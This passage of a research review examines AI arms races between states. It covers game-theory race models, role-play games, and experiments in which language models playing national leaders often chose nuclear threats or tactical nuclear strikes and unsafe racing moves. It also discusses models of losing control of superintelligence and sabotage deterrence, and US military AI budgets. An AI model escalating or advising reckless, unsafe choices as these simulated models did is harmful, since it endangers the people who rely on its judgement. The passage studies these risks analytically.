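The other cases are no more conclusive. South Africa was not racing a rival of similar capability. The Soviet satellite Sputnik made the United States hurry, but the model predicts that states will cut precautions, and hurrying does not show that the United States did so.

Their evidence on decisiveness comes from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. The uncertainty had shrunk by 1942, and American spending on the bomb rose to 0.4% of national output by 1944. This fits the prediction that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. However, the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have increased spending and secrecy anyway.

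Nobody has tested any of these models against the behaviour of states developing military AI. A test would require estimates of enmity, decisiveness and the chance of a disaster, which no one has measured for a real programme. Researchers would also need to know how much testing armies skip when a rival draws closer, or whether safer software leads them to field riskier weapons. Armies have such records for some of their own programmes but seldom publish them.

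## Race experiments with people and language models, 2024 to 2026

Armies publish little about their programmes, so some researchers have studied races through games in which people or language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) act as states or companies. The researchers can record every choice and change the rules, which nobody can do with real governments.

### Role-play games about AI development

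*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the role-play game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams work towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policies and divides its AI research effort without knowing what the others are doing, and a facilitator then decides what happens.

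Most sessions had 8 to 12 players from AI companies, think tanks, universities and student groups. They knew much more about AI than the general public. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The facilitators saw three patterns of race:

- **Company against company.** This happened especially when governments gave companies a free hand.
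- **Companies backed by states.** Governments competed through their companies, for example by funding them or buying their services. This happened in most games.
- **State against state.** Governments usually had to take control of companies first. This happened in a large minority of games.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one party usually broke it. No team delayed deploying this AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. This resembles the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which the laggard takes large risks because it will probably lose otherwise.

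These findings are impressions more than measurements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly write "few" or "common" instead of giving counts, and the facilitators filled in written records for only 17 of the games. The three facilitators also designed the game, and their rulings shaped each story.

The game's rules may make cooperation look harder than it is. Once the teams have a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each of them whether it wants to cheat. The session ends soon afterwards, so a team that cheats has little retaliation to fear, whereas governments do not have a last turn. The players' refusal to delay deploying the AI is more striking, because many of them worried about AI risk in their working lives. But they may have deployed it partly to find out how the story ended.

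### Language models as rival states

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024) describes an experiment that put language models in charge of eight invented nations. Some of the nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to keep it. On each of 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals and disarmament to nuclear attack. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident. The researchers tested five models and ran each one ten times per scenario, with the same model playing all eight nations.

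Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario. The models could disarm their nations at any point, and doing so would have improved political stability and influence abroad. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions. But a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time.

Rivera and colleagues call the build-up an arms-race dynamic, but their averages do not show that any nation armed because another had. They suspect, based on the models' written reasoning, that the models equated more weapons with more security. A model that did so might keep arming even if its rivals had stopped, which would not be an arms race by Wallace's definition.

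Models from 2025 and 2026 have not been consistently more peaceful than earlier ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models had eight options for conceding, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and chose none of them in 329 turns.

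GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines had different stories, which may explain part of the difference. Each game also had a winner and a loser, which gave players little reason to concede anything.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about crises, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 also played Payne's games, so the difference in its behaviour must come largely from the task. The benchmark asked single multiple-choice questions, while Payne's games were long contests against an opponent.

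The same models rejected building nuclear weapons in at least 99% of answers but often refused to join arms control agreements. GLM, a Chinese model, refused in 72% of answers and Gemini in 69%. The arms control questions offered only two options, to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the refusals may therefore reflect the risk that other states would cheat, as in a trust dilemma, more than a preference for keeping weapons.

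The models also varied in their answers to the same question. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about crises. A result from a handful of games, such as Payne's, could therefore be quite different if someone reran them.

### Dilemmas written as stories

In crisis simulations, how much the players value each outcome is unclear. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead started from simple games with known payoffs. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma or the trust dilemma. They then tested 15 models, each playing both sides.

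In one prisoner's dilemma, the player is the defence minister of a mid-sized state that is negotiating with its main rival over autonomous weapons. The state already flies prototype drones that can find and kill people without human confirmation. The minister must either accept verifiable limits or speed up deployment, and the rival faces the same choice. In the story, speeding up alone is the best outcome and accepting limits alone is by far the worst. Grok 4.1 Fast sped up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted limits.

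Across all the stories, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. The table shows how often some models did so in the two games most relevant to military AI. In each game, that outcome requires restraint from both sides.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
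| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Newer models were not reliably more or less cooperative than older ones. GPT-5.2 showed less restraint than the older GPT-4o, but Claude Opus 4.5 showed the most restraint of any model in the prisoner's dilemma.

A self-interested player should find restraint easier in the trust dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash fit this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed more restraint in the prisoner's dilemma. They were probably responding to the stories as much as to the payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave only the payoff numbers, the models played the prisoner's dilemma selfishly about 91% of the time.

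The researchers also added institutions to the stories. The most effective, a trusted mediator who privately advises each side, raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93% across the six models tested. But in games of Chicken, letting the players exchange messages raised the share of mutual disasters from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models often pressed on after being told that their rival would back down, which is the danger Jervis saw in Chicken.

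The researchers chose this benchmark's payoffs, so its results can't show which game the great powers are playing. The benchmark also counts restraint as the right answer, although a state that shows restraint in a prisoner's dilemma loses heavily if its rival accelerates. When different models played each other, the share of best outcomes fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

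### A race game for people and language models

The closest test of race theory itself is a game that both people and language models have played. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited about 340 people online and paired them as rival companies. The rules were as follows:

1. In each round, both players choose a safe step, which moves them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5.
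2. They earn points at once. A safe step earns 1 point if the rival also plays safe and 0.6 if it does not. An unsafe step earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.
3. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
4. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie share them.
5. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk is the share of unsafe steps that player took, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player who took unsafe steps in half the rounds faces a 30% risk if the maximum is 60%.

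The rules create a strong temptation to take a small lead. These are a player's expected points in a nine-round race against a rival that plays safe throughout:

| Maximum risk | Safe every round | One unsafe round | Unsafe every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A player who takes one unsafe step wins the whole prize at little risk if the rival does not respond. If the rival plays unsafe throughout, staying safe earns a player only 5.4 points, while matching the rival is worth about 27 points when the maximum risk is 60%.

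Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who dislike risk would play safe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The first may have failed because the value of a single unsafe step hardly depends on the maximum risk, as the table shows.

Their other findings come from analyses they had not planned in advance. People were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. When the two were level and the player had just played safe, an unsafe step by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the paper's title states, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

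*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared these people with seven language models that played the same game. People chose the unsafe step in 56% of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54%, close to the human average, but it responded much less than people did to its rival's last move.

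It is unclear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for a small model that was not among them, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

They also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Adding players did not steadily increase or reduce unsafe play. This is weak evidence about Armstrong and colleagues' predictions, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

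### What the games can show about governments

The players in all of these games had little or nothing to lose but points, whereas a government that takes a reckless step may lose a war or the lives of its soldiers. Low stakes could make players more careless than officials would be, or less afraid of a rival, so researchers can't simply correct for them. The race game also leaves out most of what governments use to restrain each other, such as negotiation and inspections. The game does show that people copy a rival's risky moves even when the rival is a stranger they have no reason to hate. This makes it more plausible that states could slide into a race without much enmity, but it does not show how often they do.

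Another problem with evidence from language models is that the models were probably trained on a great deal of writing about arms races. Payne found that his models' behaviour supported several classic theories of strategy, including Jervis's work on misperception. But the models had almost certainly encountered those theories in training, so their behaviour does not independently confirm them.

Some results suggest that the models draw on what they have read. Jensen and colleagues closely examined a small sample of answers, and a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. In the full test, the models chose nuclear threats or attacks in 31% of crisis answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars write more about how conflicts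 escalate than about how they calm down, and that this might bias models towards escalation, but they did not test this. They noted that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. Payne also cites a simulated crisis between the United States and China in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

The experiments are more directly useful for judging the models themselves, which armed forces have begun to use. The instructions a model receives may matter more than which model it is. In the race game, Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk the company's chief executive was willing to take. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A defence ministry that told its model to be bold could receive bold advice and mistake it for an independent judgement.

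## Models of a race between states to superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, a disaster is little or no worse than losing the race. The same is true in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when the competitors are bitter enemies. With these payoffs, a state that is losing has little reason to fear a disaster.

Several models of a race to superintelligence published since late 2024 use different payoffs from earlier race models. In these models, the first state to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage large enough to overpower even a rival with nuclear weapons. A state could also lose control of its superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for every state, and the harm might outweigh the benefit of winning. Researchers mostly used earlier models to study how many precautions racing states would skip, whereas they use these to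 study whether a state that cares only about its own interests would race at all.

### When the RAND model gives a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, to account for risks such as misuse, war and loss of control.

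Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%. Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If *c* is 2, accelerating is worthwhile and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, neither wants to be the first to accelerate, and they are in a trust dilemma. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*.

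The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate *c*, but they expect the incentives to favour acceleration until both countries recognise the risks and each knows that the other does.

They also let the game continue over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each and ordinary profits from AI until then. In the example with *c* at 2, accelerating yields 0.4 more than the baseline pace in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, the baseline pace must yield about 0.04 more than accelerating in each of the other rounds to make up for this. If the chance is 50%, it must yield 0.4 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when states believe AGI is close.

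### Why Katzke and Futerman expect a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) addressed *The Manhattan Trap* to Americans who want a government project to reach superintelligence before China. They accepted these advocates' premise that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but argued that this premise makes racing self-defeating.

A nuclear-armed rival that believed the premise would see the American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Secrecy would not help much, because China would keep up if it could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if it could not.

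If the premise is true, the winner is also more likely to lose control of its AI. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up, and that pace leaves little time to develop ways to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which could end American democracy.

These dangers are good reasons to prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but states have that preference in a prisoner's dilemma too. In a trust dilemma, a state must also prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Most of the dangers also threaten a lone racer, which could be attacked or lose control of its AI, but they may not be large enough to outweigh the prize. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and suggest that any non-negligible risk is enough to create a trust dilemma.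 That is too strong, since a small risk may be worth taking for a large enough prize.

The models are more convincing about how much a state's choice depends on its expectations. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States builds because it considers every outcome of China building superintelligence as bad as losing control. A treaty that reduced the chance of China building it to less than 10% would make the United States stop.

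### The cost of losing control

Roussel and colleagues calculated how bad a catastrophe must be for states to prefer a pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause is temporary and allows full precautions, and one of the states still reaches superintelligence in the end. If the winner raced, there is a 15% risk that it loses control. The outcome also depends on four quantities:

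- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, in units of a safe win, so that a *C* of 3 means a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good;
- technological uncertainty, which reduces how reliably the more capable state wins.

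In the simplest case, the two states are equal, the winner takes all, and a state that races alone is certain to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × *C*.

| State A | State B | Value to A | If *C* is 1 | If *C* is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
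| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Races | Races | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15*C* | −0.15 | −0.60 |

Racing alone is worth the same as a mutual pause when *C* is about 2.3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a trust dilemma above it. The general formula in the paper's appendix gives the same threshold for this case. However high *C* is, a state does better to race if its rival is racing, because pausing would guarantee the rival's victory without reducing the 15% risk.

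In the full model, a state that pauses against a racer may still win by luck, and its superintelligence is then safe. Pausing is therefore better even against a racer if *C* is high enough. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by what the states do. The table gives the values of *C* for each world, calculated from their formulas assuming that the winner takes all and uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale).

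| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption: both race | Subversion: only the laggard races | Trust: both race or both pause | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal states) | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

Subversion occurs only when one state is well ahead. A leader with an 88% chance of winning has little need to race, but if it pauses, the laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing. Roussel and colleagues' formulas show that the temptation to race is greatest at a moderate lead, where the leader's chance is about 79%, although they write that it is greatest when the states are evenly matched. At a moderate lead, the laggard expects little from a mutual pause, and the leader is not far enough ahead to pause while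 the laggard races.

A pause is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. For equal states, lowering that advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold for a pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. This uncertainty is how much luck decides the winner, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also varied, under the name decisiveness. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their model one state always succeeds.

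The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumption that a pause removes all risk. If superintelligence built after a pause still had a 10% chance of escaping control, the threshold in the simplest case would rise from 2.3 to 8. The 15% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from surveys that asked AI researchers about the chance of very bad outcomes, not about the extra risk a race would cause.

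A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a similar model and reaches a higher threshold. At a 10% risk, it finds a trust dilemma only if a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The simplest case above would give a threshold of four at that risk. The thresholds differ because in the post's model nobody builds superintelligence during a pause, so a pause is worth 0 instead of 0.5. A state has more reason to pause if it expects to share in safe superintelligence later than if it must give it up indefinitely.

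### Why a shared disaster might not slow the racers

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, Tan (2026) concluded that the size of the disaster makes no difference to the race. Tan's model begins when the race is already under way, and each state chooses between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so.

Suppose that deployment costs 10 and that safe AGI is worth 30 to the state that deploys it and nothing to the other. Whichever state deploys, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 100. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6, and letting the rival deploy is worth −20. The state therefore deploys, even though it expects a net loss. If each state lost 1,000 in a disaster, the two values would be −186 and −200, and the state would still deploy. Deploying is better by 14 in both cases because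 the expected loss from disaster is the same for either choice.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region widens as the disaster gets worse, because a larger prize is then needed to justify deployment while the temptation to go first stays the same. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a more destructive war gives a state more reason to hold back, because a state that refrains from a first strike normally survives.

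This result is compatible with the RAND model and with the simplest case above. In both, a state whose rival is racing does better by racing too, however bad a catastrophe would be. Tan leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys, and says that the RAND model covers the earlier choice of whether to start racing. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore prevent a race from starting, but it gives a state no reason to drop out alone. Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy regardless seems too pessimistic for a competition that lasts years and gives both governments many chances to stop.

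Fear of disaster can even speed up a race if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, then by its own estimate, going first reduces the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 100 if it would mean a loss of 1,000, so the state has more reason to race when it expects a disaster to be worse.

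Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. In the example, a 40% share would make competing states wait as long as a planner acting for both would. But a state that had just gained decisive power over its rival could refuse to hand over the share, and the model does not specify who would enforce the guarantee. Tan's other remedy is a large deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits is impossible for the worst disasters.

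### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected that if a state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would stop it by attacking the project. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, so no great power would wait for a rival to finish building one. The threatened state could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs or, at the extreme, physically attack its data centres. Knowing this, states would not try for dominance. They thought sabotage was relatively easy and that this deterrence already existed. Their strategy combined deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to stay competitive with other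 states.

In the models above, a credible threat of sabotage would lower the value of racing alone, but it would deter a state only if sabotage left that state worse off than if it had never raced. With a *C* of 1, a lone racer gets 0.70 and a mutual pause is worth 0.50. If sabotage left the racer with nothing, a 29% chance of it would make racing unattractive. If sabotage only returned both states to a pause, even near-certain sabotage would not deter a state, because it would lose nothing by trying.

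*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. Adding the chance of a first strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation may become possible only when the model includes the growing risks of misuse and loss of control.

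In Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*|

In an essay for RAND, Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible and would be destabilizing. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to strike, because no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. Each side would also watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over a misread signal. Mazarr adds that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could safely strike first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

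Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal partly answers the first objection, since covert interference does not require hundreds of air strikes. But nobody knows whether cyberattacks alone could stop a large project. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack may therefore be too weak to deter states early in a race and most dangerous near the end.

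Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and make its infrastructure harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win or slow the race. A state can strengthen its defences without its rival's consent, but stronger defences would not protect it from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

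### Whether a lead would be decisive

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. New weapons would still take years to test and manufacture, so a rival would have time to respond. James Fearon, whose model of arming appeared in 2011, doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. His essay is in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between states more stable.

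The main reply is that AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a very large one before rivals catch up. Rendall and colleagues consider this possible but uncertain. They add that a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still make a state strike early in a crisis. Mazarr agrees that perceptions matter but sees no sign that either government expects a sudden defeat. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model.

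Restraint becomes easier when a lead is less decisive. In the simplest case, halving the winner's advantage lowers the threshold for *C* from 2.3 to about 0.7. AI too weak to defeat every army would probably also do less harm if it escaped control. But even if *C* also halved, from 2 to 1, the game would still change from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma.

### Whether leaders fear losing control

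A state acts on its leaders' estimate of *C*, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, and 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year thought AI posed risks to humanity. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

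This is good evidence of growing concern but weak evidence that *C* has risen, because *C* in the model is relative to the value of winning. A leader who comes to believe that superintelligence could end humanity probably also comes to believe that it could dominate the world, and the second belief raises the value of winning. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less afraid both of a rival's project and of losing control of their own. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and describe an administration determined to remove regulatory barriers. They also think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so American leaders may be overestimating the competition.

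Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates, and claim only that a pause may be closer to states' interests than most people assume. Neither they nor their critics have measured how any leader weighs the harm of a catastrophe against the benefit of victory.

### Whether states could verify a pause

Even when *C* is high enough for a trust dilemma, each state needs some confidence that the other has paused. The simplest case shows how much:

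| *C* | Confidence needed that the rival has paused |
|---|---|
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 14% |

This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification can be far from perfect and still work if both states see a race as extremely dangerous. If they see it as only somewhat worse than a pause, inspectors would have to be very reliable.

Katzke and Futerman use research by Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why inspection is difficult. Monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is already used throughout the economy, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and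 no economy depends on it yet. States could also keep these centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about the armed forces.

However, satellites cannot show what a data centre is training, and companies also build very large ones for commercial AI. Inspectors would need reliable informants or access to the computers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

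Good monitoring could also make a race more dangerous near its end. Tan expects it to ease the pressure on both states while neither is close to AGI, since each can see that it has time to be careful. But if the state that is behind learns that its rival is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe system at once to avoid losing.

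## What states spend, buy and field, 2022 to 2026

Budgets and contract notices show what armed forces are doing with AI now. American records are detailed, but the spending in them is hard to add up. China's armed forces publish thousands of purchase notices, but the government gives no total for military AI spending.

### American requests for AI and autonomy

In June 2025 a reporter asked Pentagon officials how much they wanted for AI in the 2026 fiscal year. According to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, an official answered with a figure for something else: $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". The Pentagon had never listed this as a separate category before. It divided the request roughly as follows:

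| Type of system | Request for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | $9.4 billion |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion |
| Software and other shared technology | $1.2 billion |
| Underwater vessels | $0.7 billion |
| Ground vehicles | $0.2 billion |

The underwater figure comes from Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The official transcript gives $7.34 million instead of $734 million, but with that figure the parts would add up to about $900 million less than the total.

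Most of this money is for vehicles, including drones that a person flies by remote control. Only the $1.2 billion is mainly for software, and the total does not cover AI that sorts intelligence or plans supplies. The total is also hard to check because the money is scattered across 348 budget lines, which Sherman (2025) found by searching the budget documents for words such as "autonomous" (*Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

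In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, asked for far more. These are the main items in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026):

| Item | Request for fiscal 2027 | Of which one-time money |
|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion |
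| Defences against drones | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion |

The $74 billion or $75 billion reported for drones is the sum of the last two rows. The $54.0 billion is the closest equivalent to the 2026 request of $13.4 billion and is four times as large, but the Pentagon would spend the one-time part of it over several years. The rest is $14.8 billion, only 10% more than the 2026 request.

Much of the one-time money would not buy AI either. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $39.2 billion into $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $13.5 billion for logistics such as leased sites and container platforms, $4.5 billion for software and controls that let drones work together, and $4.3 billion for training and staff. The $46.0 billion is for computing. The Pentagon has been buying separate clusters of AI chips as needs arose, and wants to replace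 them with shared, government-owned infrastructure, including regional centres and small units that troops can move. Another $2.3 billion would go to a network for directing fire and to the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-footage project of 2017.

Three quarters of the money in the table depends on a $350 billion package that Republicans would have to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that avoids a filibuster in the Senate. They had not passed it by mid-November 2026, and Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that it was unclear whether enough of them supported it. Congress had not passed the ordinary budget either. The fiscal year began in October under a stopgap law that freezes spending levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). On 3 December, *Lawmakers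 Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) described talks on another stopgap and quoted a budget expert who saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the ordinary part of the request in full.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group, which had received $225.9 million in 2026. A Senate draft, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *DEFENSE, 2027*, adds $3 billion for the group, which is about 5% of the request but 13 times the group's previous budget. American spending on drones is therefore likely to grow quickly even if Congress rejects most of the Pentagon's request.

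### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon made its request three months after adopting an AI strategy meant to turn the American military into an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to integrate AI into various military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". He also wrote that the military must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend, because moving too slowly is riskier.

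The strategy includes a set of "pace-setting projects", for which the Pentagon requested an extra $500 million. The money would help automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The projects are also supposed to show the rest of the department how fast it should move to stay ahead of its adversaries.

Hegseth's statement is the clearest official support so far for the fear of a race to the bottom on safety. Scharre had to infer from the V-22 that a hurried military might accept more risk, whereas Hegseth openly told the American military to do so and gave the race as the reason. His statement sets priorities and does not show that anyone has skipped a test. Accepting more risk could also be right for some uses. A maintenance program that sometimes orders the wrong part does limited harm, and delaying it means going without its benefits. The same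 trade-off is much harder to defend for software that chooses targets, but Hegseth's general rule treats both kinds of software the same way.

### What China's armed forces ask for and buy

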